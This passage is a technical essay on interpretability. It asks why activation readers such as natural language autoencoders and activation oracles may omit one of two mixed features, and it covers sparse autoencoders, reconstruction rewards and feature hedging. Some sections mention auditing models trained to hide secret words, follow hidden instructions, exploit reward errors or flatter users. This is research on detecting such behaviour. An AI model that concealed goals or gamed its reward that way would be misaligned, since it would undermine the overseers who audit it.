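Costa and colleagues also trained MP-SAEs on four image models. The MP-SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than other SAEs with the same number of active features. Their results on language are preliminary and come from a four-layer model with about a million parameters, trained on simple stories. On that model, the MP-SAE's reconstructions kept improving when it used more features than in training, while those of an SAE with a fixed number of features got much worse. Better reconstruction is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the additional features are the ones the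 model uses.

### Four concepts in one sentence

A more direct test is to put several known concepts in the same text and try to read each of them from a language model's activations. Mueller, Lee and colleagues did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), using sentences generated from a grammar. Each sentence had a voice (active or passive), a tense (past or present), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They generated 382,884 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and used two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

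They first trained a *linear probe* for each value of each concept. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation's entries with a threshold. At the middle layer of both models, the probes were almost perfectly accurate on their own concept and at chance on the other three. All four concepts were therefore present in the same activation, and each could be read without confusing it with the others.

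SAEs did considerably worse than the probes when each concept was scored by its correlation with the single feature that tracked it best. A classifier that used all of the SAE's features could still recover the concepts, so the information was in the code. Each concept was spread over many features, although most features responded to only one concept. Mueller and colleagues found that a probe restricted to a few SAE features kept improving as features were added, up to at least ten. A reader that is given one of those ten directions gets only part of the concept.

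The researchers then made two concepts occur together more often in the training data, so that positive sentences, for instance, were more often about science. The probes' scores stayed fairly steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then began to fall. Most of the SAEs also got worse above that point, but a variant trained on the differences between pairs of activations held up until the two concepts always occurred together.

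Another experiment in the paper comes close to adding two features. Mueller and colleagues raised an SAE feature to five times its highest normal value, which amounts to adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation. They measured the effect on each concept with probes at the last layer, then repeated the experiment with two features at once. The joint effect was very close to the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00 (1 would be a perfect prediction). If later layers had responded only to the stronger addition, the effects would not have summed this way.

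That is good evidence that both additions can survive the rest of the model's computation, at least when they are this strong. But unrelated concepts changed too. For all but one of the SAEs, the ratio of the change in the target concept to the total change in all the unrelated ones averaged between 0.25 and 0.33, so the unrelated changes together were usually three or four times the size of the intended one. This is partly because the total included several unrelated concepts, but pushing one feature clearly changed more than one concept.

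The concepts were also few and conspicuous, and the probes were trained on labelled examples of each. An auditor who doesn't suspect that an activation encodes the concept of deadlines has no reason to train a probe for it. The experiment shows that someone who knows what to look for can recover a concept, but not that a general-purpose reader could find it.

### A dictionary with the wrong entries

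Both the theorem and matching pursuit assume that the dictionary contains f₁ and f₂. If f₂ is missing, matching pursuit approximates it with other directions. If those directions are random, the best match has a cosine of about 0.07 with f₂, so subtracting it removes only about 0.5% of f₂'s squared length. Removing half would take well over a hundred such steps. The output would be a long list of weak, unrelated features that wouldn't suggest deadlines.

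Extra dictionary entries can also cause trouble. Suppose that "coffee" and "morning" are perpendicular, and that the dictionary also has a direction for "morning coffee" exactly halfway between them. The sum of the first two at equal weights is then 1.41 times the third, so the shortest description has one entry, and matching pursuit finds it in one step. When the smaller weight is less than about 0.41 times the larger, matching pursuit picks the dominant feature first and the subordinate one next. Above that ratio, it starts with the compound. A reader that writes "morning coffee" for the equal-weight sum would be giving the shortest correct description in that dictionary. This raises the possibility, taken up later, that SAEs merge features that often occur together.

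Real directions are not random either, and related concepts may have directions that lie close together. Meng and colleagues listed three pairs of related features, and the largest cosine among them was 0.18. If that were the largest in the whole dictionary, the theorem would still cover sums of three features. But one pair of near-duplicates anywhere in the dictionary, with a cosine of 0.9, lowers the bound to 1.06. The theorem then guarantees nothing about any sum of two features, even if neither belongs to that pair.

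Tropp calls μ a "blunt instrument" for this reason, and gives a condition that can be checked for particular features. Two features can be recovered if every other direction's cosines with f₁ and f₂ add up, ignoring signs, to less than 1 − |c|. Near-duplicates elsewhere in the dictionary then don't prevent recovery. The "morning coffee" direction doesn't meet this condition, because its two cosines add up to 1.41.

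Recovery becomes less reliable when f₁ and f₂ point in similar directions. After matching pursuit subtracts f₁, the reading on f₂ is b·(1 − c²), where b is the weight of f₂ and c is the cosine between the two features. This is almost the full weight when the cosine is 0.02, but only 19% of it when the cosine is 0.9. At that cosine, a weight of 0.3 would leave a reading of 0.057. That is enough to identify f₂ in a perfectly clean vector, where the false readings are even smaller, but not in one that contains much else. The first-pass reading doesn't help, because a direction with a cosine of 0.9 to f₁ reads 0.9 even if f₂ is absent.

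Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) note in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* that sparse recovery is unstable under noise for some dictionaries, but stable if the vector combines few enough directions and the dictionary has a favourable structure. How well recovery works on activations therefore depends on how much of an activation the dictionary fails to capture.

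### What SAEs leave unexplained

SAEs fail to capture a good deal. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the difference between activations and their SAE reconstructions in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using SAEs with about 60 active features per token, they fitted a curve for the share of variance left unexplained by a dictionary of W entries:

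unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

This gives a share of 31% for a dictionary of 16,384 entries, 27% for 65,536 and 22% for about a million. If the curve also applies to larger dictionaries, the share never falls below 18.6%.

We can make the earlier example more realistic by using the middle figure, so that the 52 features make up 73% of the vector's squared length and random noise makes up the other 27%. The noise alone then produces typical false readings of about 0.07, and the largest is about 0.3. After matching pursuit has removed all the strong features, f₂ also reads about 0.3, so the method could pick either f₂ or the best false candidate. The noise has about 200 times the squared length of f₂'s contribution. A feature with this weight is easy to recover from a clean sum but is at the limit of what can be recovered from a natural activation.

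The unexplained part has structure, however. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. They infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Some of the missing content may therefore be ordinary features that a larger dictionary would include. The rest seems to be different. When the researchers trained separate SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well and learned less interpretable features.

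They also tested whether a better search would help by keeping the dictionaries of existing SAEs but replacing the one-step encoder with gradient pursuit, a relative of matching pursuit. The reconstructions improved, but the unpredictable part of the error shrank only slightly. So the one-step encoder is not the main reason for that part of the error, and a better search of the same dictionary will not recover most of it.

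None of this applies to a mixed vector that a researcher makes from two decoder directions. The vector has no unexplained part, both directions are in the dictionary, and the researcher can check Tropp's condition for the pair before showing the vector to a reader. If the condition holds, orthogonal matching pursuit is guaranteed to recover both features, whatever their weights, so a description that names only one has left out a feature that could be recovered from the vector.

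## The case that the reader drops the weaker feature

A short program with the right dictionary can recover both components of a mixed vector, so when a text names only one, the reader may have dropped the other. The best argument for this view is that nobody trains description-based readers to list everything in a vector. A natural language autoencoder learns to write texts from which another network can rebuild the vector. A verbalizer for SAE features learns to produce one label, and an activation oracle learns to answer the question in its prompt. Each can do its task well and still omit a component.

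### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first run the target model on a large body of text, about 95% of it similar to pretraining data. They take activations from a middle-to-late layer and scale each to length 1.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, which was never trained on activation vectors in place of words, so at first it writes nonsense. To give it a *warm start*, the researchers show Claude Opus 4.5 the text up to the chosen token and ask it to summarize the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next, in order of importance. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

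They measure progress by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the mean of all activations. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4.

This stage already trains the verbalizer to select which concepts to mention. Claude sees the text but not the activation, and picks a few items that would help with prediction, so it could omit a concept that has a sizeable weight in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed the same general method for the open model Qwen3-8B, but their summaries contained only two or three features.

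After the warm start, the two halves train together. Each step goes as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor turns every text back into a vector, and a program measures the squared distance between this vector and the original.
3. The reconstructor's weights change so as to reduce these distances. This is ordinary regression, with the text as input and the activation as target.
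4. The verbalizer's weights change so as to make the texts with the smallest distances more likely.

The last step needs reinforcement learning because the verbalizer affects the distance only through the words it samples. For the open models, the researchers use GRPO, which compares each text's reward with the rewards of the other texts for the same activation. Bazzani and Mossing sampled eight texts for each of 256 activations per step and ran 500 steps, for a total of about a million texts.

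Training also includes a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, the reference is the verbalizer at the start of the run. The penalty helps keep the text readable, but it also favours the habits the verbalizer learned in the warm start. If the starting verbalizer almost never adds a sixth topic, the extra reward for adding one has to outweigh the penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that the style of Claude's summaries persists throughout training.

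### What an omission costs

The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so they left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. We can compare this with the cost of leaving out one concept. Let h = f₁ + b·f₂, where the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The squared length of h is 1 + b². If the text names only f₁, the reconstructor can return f₁ at best, and what is missing is b·f₂, with a squared length of b². The share lost is

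b² / (1 + b²)

This is 8% when b is 0.3, 20% when b is 0.5 and 50% when the weights are equal. An NLA could omit the weaker concept every time at b = 0.3, and the loss would be less than half of what even the best of these NLAs leaves unexplained. At equal weights, the loss would be more than even the worst one leaves unexplained. The reward is therefore a reasonable explanation for why an NLA omits a weak component, but a poor one for why it omits a component as strong as the other.

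The comparison is a simplification, because FVE measures variance around the mean activation, while the formula above uses the whole squared length. Suppose the activations have length 1 and their mean has length 0.6. The variance is then 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so a loss of 8% of the squared length lowers FVE by about 13 percentage points. For activations of a given length, a longer mean leaves less variance, so the same omission lowers FVE more.

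For weak components, there is a further reason to expect omissions. In an NLA, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, an English description takes the place of the SAE's code. The code has a number for each feature, but a text that mentions coffee and deadlines may not indicate how much of each there is. Suppose the reconstructor gives equal weight to every concept in the text. The reward is minus the squared distance between two vectors of length 1, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues note that it runs from 0 for a perfect copy through −2 for a perpendicular vector to −4 for the opposite one. For the mixed vector, the rewards are:

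| Weight of the weaker concept | Text names only the stronger | Text names both, as equals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.08 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.59 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.3, the incomplete text earns the better reward. The two options break even at √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that, a verbalizer that can't convey amounts does better to leave the weaker concept out. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a logarithmic version of the reward, which changes the numbers but not which text scores higher.)

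A real verbalizer can convey amounts to some extent with phrases like "mainly coffee, with a hint of deadlines", and the reconstructor can learn what amounts such phrases indicate. The order of the snippets may also help, since the warm-start summaries list features by importance. No known published work measures how well reconstructors pick up on emphasis, so the true break-even point could be much lower than 0.41.

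NLAs also train on natural activations, which contain many features at once. In the earlier example of 51 features with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 0.3, the weak feature accounts for about 0.2% of the squared length and each strong one for about 2%. A verbalizer that writes four or five snippets has to omit features just as strong as the ones it names. It may then do the same for a vector with only two components, which would explain omissions at equal weights. This is a conjecture, though. The text has plenty of room for two components, and nothing in the training rewards it for ignoring half of the vector.

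### What longer training removes

Bazzani and Mossing found some evidence that training can remove useful information from the text. They tracked several tests across 12 training runs, three for each of four versions of the recipe. In one test, a judge tried to tell from the texts in which of three periods an author had written a passage of prose. In another, Qwen had to answer maths problems without writing any steps, and the judge checked whether the text named a plausible method, such as a particular formula.

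Every score improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, the scores for historical period and maths declined, while the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that helps reconstruction more displaces information that helps it little. If they are right, an NLA can get better at its training task while its descriptions become less useful to an auditor who wants to know what the activation contains.

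Other scores kept improving for most of the training. In one of these tests, the researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts to Qwen's activations at layer 12 and had the NLA describe the resulting activation at a later layer. This test resembles a mixed vector more closely than the maths test does, because the activation contains a known addition on top of its ordinary contents. Longer training helped the verbalizer name the added concept.

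The pattern was less regular for a model that had been trained, by other researchers, to exploit known errors in its reward system. The NLA's texts mentioned this behaviour more often as the NLA trained, but mentions spiked about halfway through, even though the target model did not change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not explain the spike, but suggest that the word count may be noisy or that the chance of naming any one concept may not rise steadily.

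There is also evidence that detail raises the reward. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compressed NLA texts to two or three sentences, FVE fell substantially. The reconstructor must therefore have been using some of the secondary content, and a verbalizer that left all of it out would get a lower reward.

### Cycle-consistent oracles

A system that Chalnev developed independently shows more directly that a reader can miss what is in the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as closely related to theirs. It has the same two halves and also uses a warm start, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. Chalnev calls the result a *cycle-consistent activation oracle*. The name comes from translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should come out roughly the same.

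Chalnev trained it on activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, with a limit of 128 tokens per text. The reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, but Chalnev calls the texts very lossy and says they are usually guesses about the surrounding context rather than good descriptions of the activation. In one example, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the text has Sarah giving away marbles.

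Given one of the texts, the system still picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites this as the earliest evidence that training for reconstruction produces texts that identify activations without describing them. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, so a text can pass this test while omitting nearly everything else about the activation.

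Chalnev also compared the texts with linear probes. A language model read each text and answered the same yes-or-no question as the probe. With activations from the last token, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Property | Probe | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Sports or another topic | 94.2 | 91.5 |
| Past tense or not | 97.5 | 94.5 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5 | 72.5 |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0 | 61.3 |
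| Language | 99.5 | 50.7 |

The probes have an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of the exact property being tested. Even so, the last row is the best evidence in this section for a fault in the reader. The activation almost always contained the language, but the texts were no better than a coin toss at identifying it. Chalnev had trained the system only on English, where naming the language doesn't help to tell one activation from another. A version trained on several languages got 78.5% right.

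A test with arithmetic gave a similar result. Chalnev fed Qwen expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and had the system describe the activation at the final space. For 50 problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the exact answer and contained its first digit about half the time. They mostly contained numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem. A probe at the same position identified the first digit every time.

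These are early results from one small system, and they don't involve two competing concepts. Nobody knows whether the language and the digit were weak components of the activation or strong ones that the system had never learned to report.

### One label for each direction

Readers trained on labels may stop after one concept for a different reason. SAEVerbalizer is trained with one label per direction, and its loss depends only on the probability it gives to each word of that label. For quality control, Meng and colleagues use a language model to score each label on how specific it is and how coherent a pattern the feature's top examples share, then discard those with low scores. This favours features that one short phrase can cover. No training example pairs a sum of features with two unrelated concepts, and the prompt uses the singular phrase "the target concept".

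The verbalizer can consistently omit one feature even when the weights are equal and it only slightly prefers to start with the other. Suppose it receives the sum of the coffee and deadlines features, and gives a probability of 50% to labels that begin with coffee and 40% to labels that begin with deadlines. Because it always takes the most probable next word, it begins with coffee every time. The text so far then looks like the start of an ordinary coffee label, and such labels never went on to mention deadlines in training, so the verbalizer consistently leaves deadlines out.

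The joint injections that Meng and colleagues published count against this account, since the same verbalizer wrote "deadlines and exhaustion" and "assessment and symptom". It may have learned to join two terms with "and" from labels such as "exhaustion and fatigue". One-label training therefore doesn't force a single answer, though it may make one more likely. Estimating how much more likely would require the failure rate for pairs, which nobody has published.

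### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues divided their million training examples among three tasks:

- 600,000 examples of guessing the words just before or after the activations;
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, on matters such as sentiment, tense and whether a statement is true;
- 64,000 questions about the assistant's instructions, such as what tone it has to take.

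None of these tasks requires a full list of contents. The reader can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about sentiment without reporting that the text is also about football. The most common task, guessing neighbouring words, offers no guidance on how to describe a mixed vector, because a mixed vector has no neighbouring words. In its summary of the work, Anthropic says the oracles are "not exhaustive" and contrasts them with SAEs, which can at least in principle give a complete breakdown.

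The oracles did well when the researchers knew what to ask. On models that conceal a secret word, they found the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a hidden instruction, they scored 59% against 52%. In a third test, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a name and asked the oracles about that person. The oracles for open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training.

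An open-ended test gave a different result. The oracle received the difference between the activations of an original model and one fine-tuned to give harmful advice, and had to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent then used its answers to work out what the fine-tuning had done. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the topic, such as finance, without recognising that the advice was bad. This looks like naming one component and missing the other, though Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible, because most of these models gave few harmful answers outside their topic.

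Training data strongly affected what the oracles could report. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the oracles scored best when trained on all three kinds of data. The researchers also trained two versions on 400,000 examples each, and the one whose data included the word-guessing task did better on most measures, so variety helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

Early users of the released oracles had mixed experiences. In early 2026, one group tried them on a range of safety-related questions, and a language model judged about half of the answers vague or generic. In one test, the group gave Qwen either a complete problem or one with a necessary fact missing, and found identically worded passages in its answers to both. If Qwen detected the missing fact, its activations for these passages should differ between the two versions. The oracle gave the same verdict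 for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It may have left something out, but it is also possible that Qwen did not detect the missing fact.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an attempt to fix these problems. The team wrote new training questions about what the target model was about to say, fed in activations from several layers, and increased the injection strength. The new oracles were much less vague but only slightly more capable.

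The team also found that some of the earlier failures came from how people read the oracle's answers. In a test for flattery of the user, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, because it nearly always answered no. But when one flattering and one non-flattering case were picked at random, the oracle gave "yes" a higher probability for the flattering case 83% of the time. The oracle had extracted information about flattery from the activations that did not appear in its text answers.

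One of the team's remedies for false answers could make omissions worse. They sample ten answers and trust only what appears in most of them. When they required 80% agreement on the secret-word task, only about a fifth of the cases remained, and 94% of the answers in those cases were right. Suppose a weaker concept appears in 30% of an oracle's answers, independently each time. The chance that it appears in at least eight out of ten is about 0.2%, so the filter would almost always remove it.

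### Would better training cure it?

If training causes the omissions, different training should remove them. One could add labelled SAE directions together at random weights and train the reader to name every component. The 48,000 labelled directions behind SAEVerbalizer would supply about 1.15 billion pairs. One could also keep the NLA recipe and add a reward for completeness. Neither approach appears in any known published work, but some experiments come close.

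Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA to describe the average of the activations of many consecutive tokens, so that describing long transcripts would take less compute. A feature that occurs at only one of 64 tokens enters the average at 1/64 of its strength, while a feature present throughout keeps its full strength. As the averages covered more tokens, the NLA's descriptions revealed a model's secret word less often, because the word showed up mainly at one position.

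The researchers then trained a version in which a quarter of the examples were activations averaged over 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. With wide averages, this version was better at revealing secret words and naming injected concepts, so training on mixtures can help a reader find a diluted component. However, this version was still rewarded for reconstruction. The activations in each average also came from the same passage, and two unrelated features added at chosen weights would be a harder test.

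Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding the content of the text for accuracy but not completeness, which can encourage a reader to say less. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model judge scored each text from 1 to 9 by checking its claims against the original passage and some likely continuations. The researchers instructed the judge to prefer a short text with no errors to a detailed one with some. Accuracy improved substantially, but the NLA became less likely to name injected concepts. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the texts became vague and hedged.

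This bonus could change the reward by at most 0.021 in either direction, yet it accounted for about half of the variance in the total. The reconstruction reward must therefore have varied by about 0.02 or less from text to text. If Bazzani and Mossing use the same scale as the table above, naming the weakest of the 52 features in the earlier example would raise the reward by about 0.002. A gain that small could be obscured by the other differences between texts, though a verbalizer might learn to mention weak features in general from many such gains.

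After Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded their Qwen verbalizer for naming secret words, its descriptions mentioned concealment less often. A reward for completeness would therefore have to cover every concept in the vector. It would also have to penalize naming absent concepts, or the verbalizer would score highest by listing everything.

Computing such a reward for natural activations requires a list of what is in the vector. SAEs can supply one, but they leave part of the activation unexplained and many of their labels are wrong. Sums of known directions avoid this problem, but a reader trained only on pairs may learn to give two answers for every vector. The training set would also have to include single directions and larger sums.

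If a reader with this training could name both components of pairs made from features it had never seen, that would be strong evidence that ordinary readers omit concepts because of how they were trained. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the training might have been too short or the two labels might not correspond to separate units in the model.

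## The case that the two features were never separate units

An SAE's directions are only what one training method produced from a sample of activations. The model may not use them as separate units, although the two previous explanations assume that a vector made from two of them contains two things. If the model doesn't use them separately, a description of the vector may be correct without naming both features, and it shouldn't be required to name both.

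### Scientist, German, Einstein

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues give a good example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They found an SAE feature for Einstein whose direction breaks down into smaller ones for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Suppose that these three directions, s, g and p, are perpendicular and contribute equally:

e = (s + g + p) / √3

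Adding the first two directions gives a mixed vector, h = s + g. Its cosine with each of them is 0.71, but its cosine with the Einstein direction is 0.82. The best single match in the dictionary is therefore the Einstein feature, which was not one of the two added. A reader trained to give one label could reasonably write "Einstein", and a judge searching for the words "German" and "scientist" would record two omissions.

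The researchers found such breakdowns with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Many of those directions split into parts, which often resembled the decoder directions of a smaller SAE.

Leask and colleagues also moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call *stitching*. Some of the entries improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so they captured something it had missed. Others could replace entries it already had. Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, while the entries of larger ones are often compounds. Larger SAEs change existing entries as well as adding missing ones, which they wouldn't do if they were converging on the model's own list of concepts. The same content may count as three features in one dictionary and one in another. The theorem on unique recovery can't be used to decide which dictionary is right, because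 it takes the dictionary as given.

Splitting a direction into parts with a meta-SAE doesn't show that the model uses those parts. A meta-SAE is itself an SAE, with its own size and sparsity pressure. Planck and Heisenberg were also famous German scientists, so a model that tells them apart from Einstein needs something beyond those three shared attributes. For some purposes, the whole Einstein direction may be the real unit.

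### Why the penalty favours compounds

In the earlier example, a "morning coffee" entry lay halfway between "coffee" and "morning". When both concepts are present in the amount 1, using the two separate entries gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while the "morning coffee" entry alone reproduces the same vector with a penalty of 1.41λ.

Replacing a single-concept entry with a compound lowers the loss when the concepts occur together but can raise it when they occur apart. With λ = 0.1, a two-entry dictionary containing "coffee" and "morning coffee" does as well on coffee alone as one containing "coffee" and "morning". Its loss is about 0.06 lower when both concepts are present, but about 0.47 higher when morning occurs alone, because it reproduces morning poorly. Its overall loss is lower if morning occurs without coffee less than about an eighth as often as with it. A dictionary with room for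 all three entries avoids the trade-off, and its SAE can use the compound whenever the two concepts occur together.

An informal toy-model experiment posted online in 2024 tested whether SAEs do this. Every example in the data combined one of two x features with one of two y features, just as every object has a shape and a colour. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the x features at opposite ends of one axis and the y features at opposite ends of the other. The experimenters then trained SAEs on the network's activations.

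The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, each of which stands for a pair such as x₂ with y₁. When the x and y amounts in each example were equal, only one of five SAEs found even one original feature. When the amounts varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. Some runs with a weak penalty recovered the original features, but other runs reached a lower loss by learning pairs.

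Commenters objected to calling this a failure. When the two features are added in equal amounts, every data point lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the natural axes. The SAE is trained only on the points, not on the axes the experimenters had in mind. One of the experimenters accepted this criticism of the first dataset.

The second dataset is less clear-cut because its points fill a square evenly and vary by the same amount in every direction. The penalty still slightly favours the diagonals, because the average total activity is 0.94 on them and 1 on the original axes.

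The objection supports the case against "name both features", because it implies that activations alone may not determine the true features. But the toy network does have preferred axes. Its output layer has to return the amounts of x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ separately, so it reads along the original directions. Examining how the network uses its activations could therefore have revealed the right units, even though the SAE couldn't find them.

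### Dictionaries that are too small

The reconstruction term in the SAE's loss can also merge features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few entries mixes correlated features because this improves its reconstructions.

Their simplest case has one entry and two perpendicular features, where f₂ occurs only together with f₁. Suppose f₁ occurs alone 30% of the time, both occur 10% of the time, and otherwise the activation is zero. Let the entry be a direction of length 1 that tilts from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle θ, and let the encoder and decoder share it. Ignoring the offsets, the average squared error is

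0.3·(1 − cos²θ) + 0.1·(2 − (cos θ + sin θ)²)

An entry that matches f₁ exactly has an error of 0.10, while the smallest error, 0.07, occurs at a tilt of about 17 degrees. If the two features occur together 30% of the time and f₁ alone only 10%, the best tilt is about 40 degrees, almost halfway between them. Chanin and colleagues call this *hedging* because the SAE has a lower error when it tracks both features imperfectly than when it tracks only one accurately.

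In SAEs trained on several versions of this problem, the entry learned f₁ correctly when the features were independent, though the SAE's fixed offset picked up some of f₂. When f₂ tended to occur without f₁, the entry included a negative amount of f₂. A strong sparsity penalty prevented hedging between mildly correlated features, but it did not prevent hedging when one feature always implied the other or when the two tended to occur apart.

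A wider SAE has room for both features, and it learned them correctly when they were only correlated. If one feature implies the other, however, the sparsity penalty causes a different fault, *feature absorption*. For example, an SAE's entry for US cities might fail to fire on New York because the New York entry's direction already includes "US city". Hedging gets worse as SAEs get narrower and absorption gets worse as they get wider, so changing the size reduces one fault but increases the other.

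Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 entries, added 64 entries to each, continued training, and measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 entries or fewer, but every SAE showed some.

Hedging explains unexpected words in a description better than missing ones. It mixes in features that have no dictionary entry of their own, so it shouldn't merge f₁ with f₂ when each has an entry. But both could contain the same third feature. If the coffee and deadlines directions each contain an "office" feature at a quarter of their main strength, their sum contains it at half the strength of coffee or deadlines. A text about office life would then describe something that is in the vector, although neither label mentions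 it.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-dimensional feature as *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that vary independently or two parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test because they can vary independently, and dog breed could fail because only one breed applies at a time.

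The researchers searched for irreducible features by grouping SAE directions with high cosines, reconstructing activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shape. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model. For GPT-2's days, the two axes of the plane shared at least 0.95 bits of information however the plane was rotated, whereas independent parts would share none.

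An SAE could describe every point on a circle with two perpendicular directions and their opposites, but most points would then need two active entries. The sparsity penalty is lower if the SAE instead places many entries around the circle, so that one of them is close to any given point. The dictionary then has a set of near-duplicates, each with its own label, for what the model may treat as one feature.

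If the features for the seven days of the week sit evenly around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, adding two of them gives a vector that points to another position on the circle. Monday plus Wednesday is 1.25 times Tuesday, so the best one-word description of the sum is "Tuesday", which is neither of the days added. Monday plus 0.4 times Tuesday lies 14 degrees from Monday and 37 from Tuesday, so a description that mentions only Monday names the nearest day.

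The shape in GPT-2 is closer to a cone, because another dimension represents the feature's intensity and the circle widens as intensity increases. Monday plus Wednesday points towards Tuesday but lies inside the cone's surface, at 62% of the radius of a real Tuesday with the same intensity. A sensitive reader might detect that something was wrong with the vector, but would still have no reason to report two separate days.

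This is better evidence about the model's own units than the meta-SAE results, because Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles. Their experiments indicate that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. However, the researchers still describe an activation as a sum of many separate features in nearly perpendicular subspaces, some with more than one dimension. Under that description, Tuesday added to "text in French" is a sum of two units.

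### Goodfire's case for neurons

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader criticism in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argues that researchers misdiagnosed superposition, that a network's neurons are its readable units, and that SAEs replace these existing units with an approximation. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view in 2020.

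Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now says the neuron detects a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

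He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as training goes on. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

When Cammarata and Chris Olah first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. In a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately. He estimates that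 about 90% of these ends have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says the figures depend on how strictly one defines "one thing".

Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied another Qwen model. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its expert layers on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A judge using neuron descriptions written by AI agents could tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is easier than telling them from similar passages. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

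Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model contributes "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel, though the two contexts have little in common.

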